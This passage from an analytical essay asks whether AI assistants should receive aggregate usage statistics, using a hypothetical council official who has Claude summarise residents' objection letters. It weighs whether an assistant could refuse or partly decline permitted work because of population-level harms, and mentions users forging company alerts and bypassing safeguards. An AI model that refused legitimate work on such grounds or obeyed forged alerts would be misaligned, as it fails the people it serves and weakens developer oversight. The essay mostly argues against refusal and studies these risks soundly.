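The transcript also ends before the official makes her decision. She may have read all the letters first and wanted the summary as an index, or she may never open them again. Her messages to Claude could be the same either way.

Usage data don't show what people would have done without AI. An overworked official might previously have skimmed the letters and sent everyone the same form reply. If so, Claude's summary may have put Mrs Hale's worry about building dust in the file when it would otherwise have been lost. METR, another partner in the pilot, is attempting to make this comparison for programming. It compares Claude's guesses at how long tasks would have taken without AI with how long they took with different Claude models. The early results suggest that newer models save more time, and in a check against an earlier study, Claude's guesses correlated with developers' real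 working times. That check was possible because somebody had timed the developers, but there is no record of how often officials visited a playing field after reading a letter before they used AI.

A developer can learn some of this by asking people. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey to accompany the Economic Index because it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage-based measure for their occupation indicated. A similar survey could ask officials whether they still read the letters, although some might be reluctant to admit they don't.

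The statistics also leave out some traffic. The pilot excluded business customers, and the 2025 figures of 77% and about 50% suggest that these customers delegate more than consumers do. A consumer sample would then understate delegation, and could even show the wrong direction of change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in its account of the Index's March 2026 edition that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to Anthropic's service for programmers and businesses. If Dunmere's council made the practice official policy and bought a workplace product for all its staff, the official's conversations would likewise disappear from the consumer sample, and the feed would show the practice shrinking.

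A developer also can't simply scale up its own figures to cover its rivals. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* found similarities between Claude and ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also ranked very highly for making decisions and interpreting information, while Claude ranked highly for advising and teaching others. Sharma and colleagues expect rates of disempowerment potential to vary substantially between providers, because models behave differently and attract different people.

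### Prevalence, concentration and trend, but not cause or threshold

A developer can report most reliably on how common a use is, as long as it gives the denominator and the product along with the figure. For example, it could tell the official's assistant the minimum number of conversations on the consumer site last month that involved public bodies answering objections. That figure would cover only the developer's own traffic and would not be an estimate for the country, but it would help show whether the use is rare or routine.

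Usage data can also show how concentrated use is in a few tasks. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, so use was spreading over more kinds of work. In the town-hall case, the relevant concentration is how many towns depend on the same model and would all inherit its blind spots. A developer can count town halls' conversations with its own models but not with its competitors' models, so it can measure this only partially.

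Trends are informative if the question, the product and the model that answers the question all stay the same. Usage in a single week may also reflect something temporary, such as curiosity about a new model or a deadline for planning objections. The March edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, which coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The June edition sampled more often, which makes a temporary increase easier to recognize.

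Usage statistics of this kind can't establish cause. The Oxford team in the pilot found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have cheered users up, but users who were already cheerful may also have drawn warmer replies. Sharma and colleagues want randomized trials for this reason, along with interviews and studies that follow people over several conversations. An instance that saw AI-written replies and complaints about unresponsive councils rise together could not conclude from this that the replies caused the complaints.

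The threshold of harm is even harder to determine, because it depends on conditions outside the conversations. A town with a lively local paper and accessible councillors might do well with AI summaries of every objection, but the same practice could do damage much sooner in a town where letters are the residents' only way to be heard. Finding the threshold would require studying how often councils change a plan after objections, and comparing towns that use AI for this work with similar towns that don't.

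## Ways to deliver the statistics to an instance, and the case for leaving decisions to the developer

Suppose Anthropic wants the assistant in Dunmere to know how common the official's request has become. The note below would do that. All its numbers are hypothetical.

| Field | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| Statistic | About 60,000 conversations in which someone working for a public body asked for a summary of objections or consultation responses, together with replies to send |
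| Denominator | 600 million conversations, so 1 in 10,000 |
| Time window | 2 to 29 November 2026 |
| Coverage | Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. No workplace accounts, no products that other companies build on Claude, no other developer's assistant |
| Margin of error | 54,000 to 66,000 from sampling alone (400 cases in a random sample of 4 million). Sorting mistakes could change the total by more |
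| What it does not show | How many towns or consultations this represents, whether the officials also read the letters, whether councils respond to objections any less than before |

The range in the fifth row covers only random sampling error. If the developer drew the sample again, it would usually find between 360 and 440 cases, each representing 150 conversations. Classification mistakes can distort the estimate more. If the model wrongly put one in 20,000 of the other conversations into this category, about 200 of the 400 cases would be errors and the true total would be closer to 30,000.

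The last row keeps the instance from reading too much into the total. If every official handled a consultation in one conversation, 60,000 conversations would mean 60,000 consultations. If they opened a new conversation for each letter, and each consultation drew 43 letters, as in Dunmere, the same total would mean about 1,400.

If the note said only "many towns do this", an instance couldn't tell whether "many" meant forty or forty thousand. "Towns" would be wrong, because the developer counted conversations. "Do this" could mean asking for a summary or not reading the letters, and nobody measured the second. The note would also have no date, so the instance couldn't tell whether it was still current. The instance might well repeat the claim to the official, who might repeat it at a council meeting. With the full note, the most an instance could honestly tell her is that requests like hers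 are fairly common on one company's consumer product.

### Four channels

The note is roughly 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The simplest way to deliver it is to put it in every system prompt. A developer that tracked 1,000 subjects could hardly include all the notes, which would total 200,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. If it chose ten, those 2,000 tokens would go into every conversation, including those on unrelated subjects, where they would take up room and might distract the model. The extra computation would be modest, because a developer can process an identical opening once and reuse the result.

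A fixed note is easy to inspect if the developer publishes it, since everyone gets the same text. If the developer doesn't publish it, few people would know about it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, only OpenAI can write system messages, and the businesses that build on its models may not know these messages exist. Anthropic says it will not typically interject in conversations, so adding a note to another company's product would depart from its practice. Claude can generally reveal what is in its context if a user asks, unless the material seems sensitive, and it should never deny having a system prompt.

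A database that the instance can query wastes less space. The instance gets a description of the tool, perhaps 100 tokens long, and sees the note only if it looks it up. Each lookup adds a computing step and a short wait for the user. Staff could check a log of the queries to see which figures instances had used. OpenAI and Anthropic both give instructions in a tool's output no authority, which suits statistics well.

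The weakness is that the instance has to recognize when to query the database, and the official's request looks routine. An instance could query it before every task, but that would add work to every conversation. Businesses that build on a model also decide which tools to give it and might leave this one out. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI cuts it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, so a figure that the instance looked up early could be lost.

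With an alert, software compares each request with the list of subjects and attaches the note when it finds a match, so the instance doesn't need to ask. The instance in Dunmere would get 200 tokens about consultations, and the one helping with sourdough would get nothing. The developer has to run the matching step on every request, but a small model could do it. Developers already look for violations in much the same way, using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.

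Alerts could fail in the same ways as safety classifiers. In 2024, Anthropic found that its classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs, because the text contained personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. The classifiers also missed some harmful content when the user asked for a translation. A consultation alert could go to a resident writing an objection, because the request is on a similar subject to the official's, and miss the official if she doesn't mention the letters until her fifth message. The instance might also infer from an alert that somebody thought the request worth flagging, and become suspicious of an official who has done nothing wrong. Outsiders would find this channel hard to inspect, because they would need the matching rules as well as the notes.

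Alerts that appear partway through a conversation can also be forged. Anthropic tells Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from the company, but to be less wary if the message asks for more caution. Claude would therefore be less resistant to a false statistic that a user pasted in to make it more hesitant than to one meant to make it drop a safeguard. Genuine alerts would need to be in a part of the context where text from users and documents can't appear, such as OpenAI's system messages.

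If the developer updated its figures every week, all three of these channels would deliver data between a few days and about five weeks old. Training the model on the statistics would take up no context, but the figures would be months old when the new model came out and would get older for as long as people used it. Staff could check a number only by asking the model, which might leave out the date or the denominator.

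Training can teach a model more than the developer intended. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model trained on this rule might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A model trained on figures about neglected consultations might also become wary of public officials in general. Training seems better suited to teaching a model how to read a note, such as checking the coverage before drawing a conclusion, with the numbers themselves supplied in the context. For the Dunmere official, an alert is the most likely of the four channels to bring the right note to the right instance at a reasonable cost, if the matching works.

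### How developers use aggregates now

At present, the developer's staff act on aggregate data. They did so with the spam network described earlier, and Anthropic also used its tool to find people trying to resell unauthorized access to Claude. Its Trust and Safety team can read through cluster titles, pick out one such as "incite hateful behavior", trace the accounts behind it and act against them. In 2024 the company did not let the tool's output trigger enforcement automatically, because of the risk of false alarms.

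Aggregates also help Anthropic correct its classifiers. Staff compared the analysis tool's rating of how concerning each cluster was with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two generally agreed (correlation 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed revealed the translation and CV mistakes. An instance given the same comparison could not have fixed these mistakes, because the fault was in a separate program that only staff could change.

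Data that Anthropic collects for other purposes can also lead to enforcement. When outside researchers' questions revealed violations in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic passed the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, as it routinely does with its own studies. It also shared most of these results with the researchers because it thinks the public should know about misuse, but it withheld categories that described how users had bypassed its protections.

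Developers can also change their models' instructions in response to patterns of use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, and new products among the usual reasons for revising the document. It also notes that some situations come up only when very many people use a model. Anthropic might write a guideline to warn Claude about a particular trick for getting around its safeguards, or to loosen its approach to medical questions if it has been too cautious to be useful. In each case people look at the pattern, decide what it means and change something that affects every later conversation.

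### What the published guidelines say about a narrow view

OpenAI describes an instance's limits much as Anthropic does. The assistant can rely only on information from the current interaction, and it usually lacks information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its output and what other safeguards exist. OpenAI responds by writing specific rules, which reduce the number of separate judgments the model has to make and keep its behaviour more consistent across similar requests.

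Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but it wants Claude to keep a strong presumption in favour of doing what people expect. If Claude has doubts, it should take a mild step such as raising a concern, ideally before it starts the work, because leaving a job half-finished can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. Anthropic also tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse. It wants Claude to be restrained partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

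The Model Spec mentions the kind of harm at issue in Dunmere. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". But this is the company's own promise, and it appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, ahead of the instructions to the model. OpenAI later explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first raising the ethics of the trade, even though tobacco does enormous harm in total.

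OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new passage saying that a model shouldn't privately decide "what future society should choose", because that would replace people's judgment with its own. The same passage lets the model bring up consequences the user may have overlooked, as long as the user still makes the decision. An assistant following this text could probably tell the Dunmere official how common her request had become, but it shouldn't withhold the summary because it disliked the trend.

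The revision also has a new section on context, which, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), covers how to use context, memory and personalization in proportion and with respect for privacy. In one example that thezvi reproduces, a user orders pad thai, and their old emails mention a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the assistant to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. The example concerns a fact about one person, but the same approach would also be sensible for a population figure. The assistant could mention the figure to the official and ask whether she would like it to pick out a few letters for her to read in full.

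### The case for a central rule

The main objection to giving instances these statistics is that the developer is better placed to act on them. The developer sees the whole pattern and can spend weeks comparing its figures with government records, surveying officials about whether they still read the letters, and talking to people who know how councils work. An instance has only the note, the conversation and perhaps a minute to decide what to do.

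A company can also deliberate in ways an instance can't. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI reports that the staff often reach real agreement, especially when they have to write down the trade-offs precisely.

Accountability is another reason to leave these decisions to the developer. OpenAI argues that if its only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the limits should lie, and the models would set them all. The residents of Dunmere could read a published rule about consultation summaries, complain about it and ask for a change, but they could do very little about 60,000 separate judgments.

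*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) makes the related criticism that Claude's constitution, by appealing to constitutionalism and virtue, risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. Aggregate usage context could make this worse. If an instance declined the official's request after reading a note, the company might describe the refusal as the model's own judgment, even though the company had chosen the statistic, written the note and trained the model.

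Anthropic says firm rules make more sense than judgment when mistakes would do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A mistaken structural judgment usually does little harm in one conversation, where the official loses a minute to a suggestion she didn't need, though the same mistake could recur in thousands of others. The other two conditions seem to hold. An instance can't work out from usage data where the threshold of harm lies, so it has little basis for judgment. And if figures could change what an assistant will do, some people would have a reason to give it false ones.

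Models don't always follow their developer's written rules. OpenAI tested how closely its models follow the Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test uses a small number of scenarios to cover as much of the document as possible, so the results don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary conversations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision. This weakens the case for central rules a little, but a model that doesn't always follow a written rule is unlikely to be more consistent when it has to infer the rule from a table of figures.

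### What a central rule misses

Suppose the developer requires the assistant to recommend reading the letters in full whenever an official asks for a summary of objections. This is reasonable advice in Dunmere, where reading all 43 letters at two minutes each would take about an hour and a half. It is useless for a national consultation with 12,000 responses, which would take 400 hours to read. The advice is also irritating for an official who has already read everything and wants the summary as an index, and wrong for a student practising on letters from a textbook. The developer could add an exception for each of these cases, but it would keep discovering more. The instance can often find the relevant facts in the conversation, which the developer did not have when writing the rule.

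Central action can be slow, as supporters of instance-level judgment argue. The 2026 pilot took about half a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to the Model Spec. But the delay can be shorter than these examples suggest. According to Infobae, OpenAI had published the previous version of the Model Spec on 18 August, only ten weeks before the October one. A developer could also put a new rule into a system message the day it was ready, without waiting for a new model. If an alert can deliver a statistic within days, it can deliver a rule just as quickly. The remaining delay is the time people spend thinking about the rule, and that thinking is one of the advantages of leaving the decision to them.

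A fast response also matters less for many structural effects than for a spam network. If officials stop reading letters, they will probably do so over months or years, so the developer could take a few weeks to think carefully with little harm. A sudden change, such as half the country's councils adopting a new tool in one season, would be a better reason to give instances the figures early. Even then, the developer could send a temporary instruction while it studied the problem.

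The argument from local facts is therefore the stronger of the two. But it shows only that somebody who can see the conversation should decide how to respond to this official, not that an instance should also decide whether AI-written summaries are damaging public consultation.

### People interpret the pattern, instances apply it

Those two decisions can be separated. In the intermediate design, the developer's staff study the figures and decide whether they point to a problem and what sort of help would reduce it. Each instance then decides how that conclusion applies to the task in front of it. For Dunmere, staff might write the following guideline:

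*Many officials now use AI to summarize objections and answer them. We are concerned that fewer officials may be reading the letters, though we have not confirmed this. When an official asks for both a summary and replies, do the work in full, then offer to pick out up to five letters that a summary represents poorly. Leave this out if the official has read the letters or has asked you not to make suggestions. If there are too many letters for anyone to read, offer a varied selection. Do not refuse the task on these grounds. Staff will review this guideline by 1 March 2027.*

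The developer could attach the sample note so that the instance knows why the guideline exists. This fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing documents fairly well. Anthropic tries to explain its rules to Claude so that it can recognize cases they were not meant for. It also wants Claude to depart from a guideline that would require clearly unethical behaviour, and it treats any such conflict as a sign that the guideline needs revision. OpenAI sets defaults that a user can override and lists considerations for the model to weigh where no simple rule works.

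Unlike a bare statistic, the guideline doesn't leave the hardest question to the instance. The official's assistant no longer has to guess whether 60,000 conversations is a lot, or how many letters would have to go unread before towns suffered. People who can commission a survey have made a provisional, dated judgment and ruled out the most drastic response. The instance still has to notice that there are 43 letters, find out whether the official has read them, and choose the five that the summary represents worst. Mrs Hale's might be one of them, if the summary reduces her letter about her son's asthma to "concerns about dust".

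The design depends on staff having the time and will to act. An analysis can produce thousands of clusters, and a company would write guidelines for only a small fraction of them, probably starting with those that already worried someone. A developer may also be reluctant to discourage delegation, because it earns money when people delegate. Keeping the guideline private would also limit the developer's accountability. OpenAI says the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy, and some of Anthropic's guidelines are not public either. Publishing the guideline and the figures behind it would let a council, a researcher or a resident challenge both.

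Some patterns would still have figures but no guideline, because staff hadn't reached them or couldn't agree. A cautious developer could withhold those figures until it had decided what they meant. Or it could send them with a general instruction that an instance may use them to inform the user or to offer another way of doing the task, but not to refuse the task. The instance would then have to judge whether a figure was relevant to the request and worth mentioning.

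## How a population figure could change a decision about one task

A figure is relevant to a request only if a different value could change what the instance does. An easy way to test this is to change the numbers in the Dunmere note. If the assistant would write the same summary and replies whether officials had made such requests in 60 conversations last month or 6 million, the note is of no use to it, however accurate the count.

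Decision theorists call this kind of usefulness the value of information:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of affairs, $a$ is a response, and $U(a,s)$ is how much good that response does in that state. The first term is the average result for an instance that learns the state before it chooses. The second is the best average result for an instance that chooses without knowing it. If the same response is best in every state, the two terms are equal and $V$ is zero.

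Suppose that offering to pick out five letters does 1 point of harm by using up the official's time and patience. The offer also does 5 points of good if officials around the country have stopped reading objections, and none if they haven't. An instance that sees a 30% chance that they have stopped does best by always making the offer, for an average gain of 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. An instance that knew the answer would make the offer only when it was needed and gain an average of 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2, so knowing is worth 0.7 points. If the offer did no harm, both would gain 1.5 and knowing would be worth nothing. The Dunmere note is worth less than 0.7 because it doesn't show whether anyone read the letters.

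The more a response costs the official, the more the instance needs to know before choosing it.

| Response | What it means in Dunmere | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Help as asked | Write the summary and the 43 replies | The request itself |
| Mention the pattern | Add a sentence on how common such requests have become | A reliable figure for prevalence |
| Offer another way | Do the work and pick out letters that the summary represents poorly | Prevalence, and some reason to think that letters go unread |
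| Propose a human reader | Draft the replies and suggest that an official read the letters before sending them | The same, in a case where reading is practical |
| Decline part of the task | Write the summary but not the replies | Evidence that the replies do harm and that an offer would not help |
| Decline | Write nothing | Evidence that the practice is near a threshold of serious harm and that nothing milder would work |

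A usage figure alone could not justify either of the last two rows. The table leaves out quietly writing a vaguer summary to push the official back to the letters, because Anthropic rules that out. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so and not present weaker work as its best.

### One answer or a rate of answers

Anthropic asks Claude to consider several things when weighing a possible harm, including how much difference its help makes and how many people the harm would affect. In Dunmere these two considerations favor opposite answers. If 3,000 of a country's 10,000 towns already let nobody read objections, adding Dunmere would raise the share from 30% to 30.01%. An instance that counts only its own answer will therefore always agree to help. Instances in other towns will agree by the same correct arithmetic, and together they can bring about a result that none of them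 would have chosen.

An instance can instead treat its answer as a sample of what the model does with all requests of this kind. This is realistic to the extent that instances answer alike. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused or answered when given the same prompt several times. With the model's randomness turned off, a single run agreed with the overall verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time. At a common setting with more randomness, agreement was 90.3%. Real officials word their requests differently, so instances in different town halls probably agree less often.

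Models from different companies can have habits in common too. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes asking 44 models from more than a dozen laboratories to pick a word, and 41% of the answers were "serendipity". Picking a word is very different from judging a request about planning objections, but the result makes it less safe to assume that rival assistants would offset each other's tendencies.

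The model is therefore choosing a rate of response across everyone who asks. Imagining 1,000 users sending the same message helps the model reason this way, but it doesn't supply the actual number of requests. Anthropic also recommends thinking in terms of policies when someone may have split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. With a structural effect, the pieces come from thousands of people who haven't coordinated.

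Moral philosophers have a related test, universalization, in which a person asks what would happen if everybody did the same. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tried it on language models that shared a simulated stock of fish. The researchers added a sentence to each model's memory, warning that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone caught more than a certain amount, and they report that this helped the models to keep the fishery going. They could calculate that amount because they had designed the simulation, but nobody has calculated an equivalent limit for unread letters.

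Universalization is also a moral test rather than a forecast. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) compares it with a model of how acts spread through imitation. Imagining that everyone joins in is a fair guide to what will happen if acts multiply as people copy them, but a poor one if imitation dies out. Instances of one model don't need to imitate each other to act alike, so imagining that they all do the same thing is closer to a forecast. That forecast covers only the people who actually ask, and usage figures can supply their number.

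### A worked example with 10,000 towns

Suppose a country has 10,000 towns, again an invented number. In 3,000 of them, officials no longer read objections. In another 4,000, officials still read them but this month ask an AI assistant to take over completely: reading the letters, summarizing them and sending the answers. In the remaining 3,000, officials read the letters and don't ask for help. We assume for now that one model receives all 4,000 requests, and that officials keep reading the letters if the assistant offers a different kind of help.

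If instances agree to full delegation at a rate $p$, the share of towns where nobody reads objections becomes

$$\frac{3{,}000 + 4{,}000\,p}{10{,}000}$$

Always agreeing ($p = 1$) gives a share of 70%, and never agreeing ($p = 0$) gives 30%. To keep the share at or below 50%, the 4,000 requests can add at most 2,000 towns, so $p$ can be at most 0.5. Changing the model's overall rate from 0 to 1 raises the share by 40 percentage points, of which each instance's choice accounts for 0.01.

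Someone has to set the 50% limit, whether from research or after a political argument about what residents are owed, because the statistics can't supply it. A limit of 40% would lower the highest acceptable rate to 0.25. With a limit of 75%, the model could agree every time, and the figure of 3,000 towns would fail the test of usefulness because it would not change the model's decision. If the limit were 25%, the country would already have passed it, and even a model that always refused could not bring the share back down.

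A rate of 0.5 is also awkward to carry out. If each instance in effect tossed a coin, Dunmere might get full delegation while a neighbouring town with the same number of letters and an equally busy official did not. Anthropic lists equal and fair treatment among the values that Claude should weigh, and the assistant could not give either official a good explanation for the difference. The limit would not hold for long either, because officials who were turned down could open a new conversation and ask again. If they all tried once more, 75% of those who asked would get agreement and the share would reach 60%. The same would happen if half of the officials who were turned down went to another company's assistant.

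A better way to stay within the limit is to respond to differences between towns that matter, such as the number of letters. The assistant could agree when there are far too many for anyone to read and propose a human reader when there are 43. Alternatively, it could do the work for every town and always offer officials a selection of letters to read. If half of the officials accepted, 2,000 towns would keep a human reader and the share would stop at 50% without the assistant refusing any town. But the officials would then determine the rate, and the developer would have to find out how many of them actually read the selection.

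All this assumes that the developer knows how many towns nationally have already stopped reading, but it may get this wrong because its data cover only its own customers. Suppose its customers are 4,000 of the country's 10,000 towns and are slower than average to delegate, so that only 400 of them have stopped reading. If the developer took them as typical, it would estimate 1,000 towns nationally when the true number is 3,000. It would then expect agreeing to all 4,000 requests to bring the share of towns that have stopped reading to 50%, when the true result would be 70%. The developer's assistant would also receive only some of the requests. If 1,600 went to it and 2,400 went to rivals that always agreed, the share would reach 54% even if the developer's assistant never agreed.

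### Judging one person by a group rate

The instance doesn't need to suspect the official who is asking, though a figure about towns can easily lead it to. Unread letters weaken a consultation in the same way whether she is lazy or has a hundred other files on her desk, so the instance can make a structural judgment without judging her motives. Whether she has read the letters does matter, because it determines whether an offer to pick some out would help. The group rate is a reasonable starting point for estimating that until the conversation provides something better.

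Suppose 6,000 of every 10,000 officials who ask for both a summary and replies never open the letters. The Dunmere official then remarks that Mrs Hale's letter is the one that worries her. Perhaps 1,600 of the 4,000 officials who had read their letters (40%) would make such a remark, and 240 of the 6,000 who hadn't (4%). The chance that she hasn't read them therefore falls from 60% to 13% (240 of 1,840). If she had told the assistant that she had read them, the group rate would hardly matter.

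Language models have a mixed record on this kind of reasoning. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected group rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that people and models do better with counts, such as 6,000 in 10,000, than with percentages. Newer models seem better with probabilities in general. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) mentions a study that found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's probability judgments and 58.5% of people's.

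Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. In one experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, was told that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how often doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate what its second answer should have been. The models' second answers were very close to the calculated ones.

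This evidence is weaker than it seems. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given that estimate, the person who operated had to be the doctor, whatever the model had first thought about men and women, so the task hardly tested whether it could balance a group rate against evidence about one person. The second half of the study is more worrying for this proposal. When the models judged a person who had reasoned from group rates as they had, they condemned that person's competence and morals more strongly than human participants did. An assistant might reason from figures about officials itself and then scold an official for guessing that most objectors on Mill Lane simply dislike change.

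Doctors have long used aggregate figures to make decisions about individual patients. An antibiogram is a table, usually drawn up once a year, of how often each antibiotic works against the bacteria found in a hospital's patients. Laboratory tests on a patient's own bacteria have traditionally taken about two days, and someone seriously ill can't wait that long. Weiss and Basu (2026), in *Point-Counterpoint*, describe a common rule that a drug should be used first only if at least 90% of the samples in the table were susceptible to it. A change from 91% to 89% can therefore change a prescription, so the figure passes the test of usefulness. It stops mattering once the patient's own result arrives, which can take only 4.5 to 8 hours with newer tests.

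Basu argues that the tables will soon be obsolete and gives the example of a diabetic patient with repeated urinary infections who has already taken drugs from the same family as ciprofloxacin. The table might show 91% for ciprofloxacin, which satisfies the rule, but this patient's history makes it a poor choice. In one study Basu cites, antibiograms scored between 0.576 and 0.715 at predicting resistance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weiss replies that many patients never get a result of their own. For example, tests find no bacteria in 50% to 80% of cases of fever with a dangerously low white blood cell count.

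The evidence that antibiograms improve treatment is encouraging but thin. *Drug-resistant bacteria in the critically ill* cites a study of bloodstream infections in which choosing the first drug from a local table was associated with fewer deaths and shorter stays in intensive care, but the hospital staff who consulted the table may have been more careful in other ways. *Diagnostic Bacteriology in District Hospitals in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that such data led to better treatment of children in a rural Congolese hospital. *Evaluation of the Impact of Antibiogram Availability and Utilization on Antibiotic Use* reports a survey of 176 healthcare providers in Saudi Arabia, in which 69% said they had noticed a change in prescribing after their hospital introduced an antibiogram. The survey relied on their impressions rather than on prescriptions.

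Hospitals also face a trade-off between how well a figure fits a group of patients and how reliable it is. Antibiotic resistance in a surgical intensive care unit can differ considerably from the hospital average, so a table for that unit would suit its patients better. But the usual standard calls for at least 30 samples of a species, and *AntibiogramDSM* notes that many smaller institutions have too few to divide up. A developer would have the same problem if it tried to give Dunmere a figure for small towns with no local newspaper.

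Specialists at Weiss's hospital turn the table of local resistance rates into advice, which the treating doctor applies to the patient. For example, when a blood test finds the bacterium *E. coli* without known resistance genes, the result comes with a recommendation of one drug for infections that began outside the hospital and another for patients who are critically ill or caught the infection inside. This approach is close to the guideline suggested for the town halls. But unlike an instance in a town hall, the doctor has an agreed threshold and often gets a later laboratory result that shows whether the choice was right.

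### Reading a majority as approval

Psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from an injunctive norm, which is what most people approve of. A usage figure is descriptive, but an instance that learned that 70% of towns let AI answer their objections might take this as a sign that the practice is acceptable. In a structural judgment, a higher share should make the instance more careful, but this mistake would make it more willing to agree.

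Careful wording may help. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can spot passages that exploit readers' biases, treats a survey result as harmless when it is reported with its sample size and limits. It counts a line about millions of parents who have "already switched" to a new baby formula as an appeal to the crowd. The sample note for Dunmere is harmless by this standard, but "most towns do this now" is an appeal to the crowd.

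Still, models do move towards a reported majority. Many tests of this copy an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about 32% of those trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) replaced the lines with sentences with a missing word and tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

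Each model first filled each gap 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and later after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. When that word was one the model favoured, one participant raised the share of times the model chose it by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. When the model had never produced the word but its meaning was close, ten participants raised the share by 30 points. For words with a very different meaning, the change was about zero. With ten participants and a favoured word, the shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

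The official's request is the kind of case where these shifts were largest, because a model might well give either answer unprompted, helping as asked or suggesting that she read some letters. The numbers may not carry over to her request, since following the majority does no harm when two words fit a sentence equally well. A list of ten participants is also different from a dated statistic. But going from five participants to ten changed the average shift by less than 3 points, so a model might respond to the presence of a majority but very little to its size. If so, a population figure would lose most of its value.

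Uncertainty may strengthen the effect. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models made medical, legal and investment decisions using one clue of their own and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how accurate each source was, so the researchers could compare the weight the models gave it with the correct weight of 1. In the medical and investment tasks, where sources were right 67% and 70% of the time, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where sources were right only 55% of the time, they gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers' decisions a weight of more than 1.55.

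Suppose that a model's own clue points to acquittal and two advisers predict a conviction. If the model weighted all three correctly, one adviser's prediction would cancel the clue and the other's would leave a 55% chance of conviction. With the weights from the experiment, the model would estimate about 61%. The experiment paired each level of accuracy with a different subject, so something about legal cases could also explain the result. If uncertainty is the cause, structural judgments are very vulnerable to the same error, because an instance has very little other evidence when it considers whether a practice is harming the country.

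*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found that successive generations of GPT, Claude and Qwen models increasingly resisted users who confidently sought agreement. But when the user sounded tentative, all 45 models in that test agreed more often than they did with a neutral statement, by an average of 20 points. Models might accept a carefully hedged statistic just as readily.

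None of these experiments gave a model a usage figure and asked it to judge a cumulative harm. A developer could test this fairly easily by sending the official's request many times with the share of towns set at 5%, 50% and 95%, and then with an equally prominent figure about something irrelevant. If the model offered to pick out letters more often as the share rose, it would be using the figure as intended. If it offered less often, it would probably be conforming to what most towns do.

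People's reactions matter as well, because an instance may pass the figure on. Hotel guests reuse their towels more often if they learn that most earlier guests did, a finding that *CoBRA* (2025) has adapted into a test for language models. Telling people what others do can also work against the purpose of a message. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, hung reports on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Each report gave the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. A random half also got a hand-drawn face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more.

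| Household | Message | Daily use before | Change after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Figures only | 21.47 kWh | −1.22 kWh |
| Above average | Figures and a frown | 20.63 kWh | −1.72 kWh |
| Below average | Figures only | 10.38 kWh | +0.89 kWh |
| Below average | Figures and a smile | 10.34 kWh | +0.24 kWh (not significant) |

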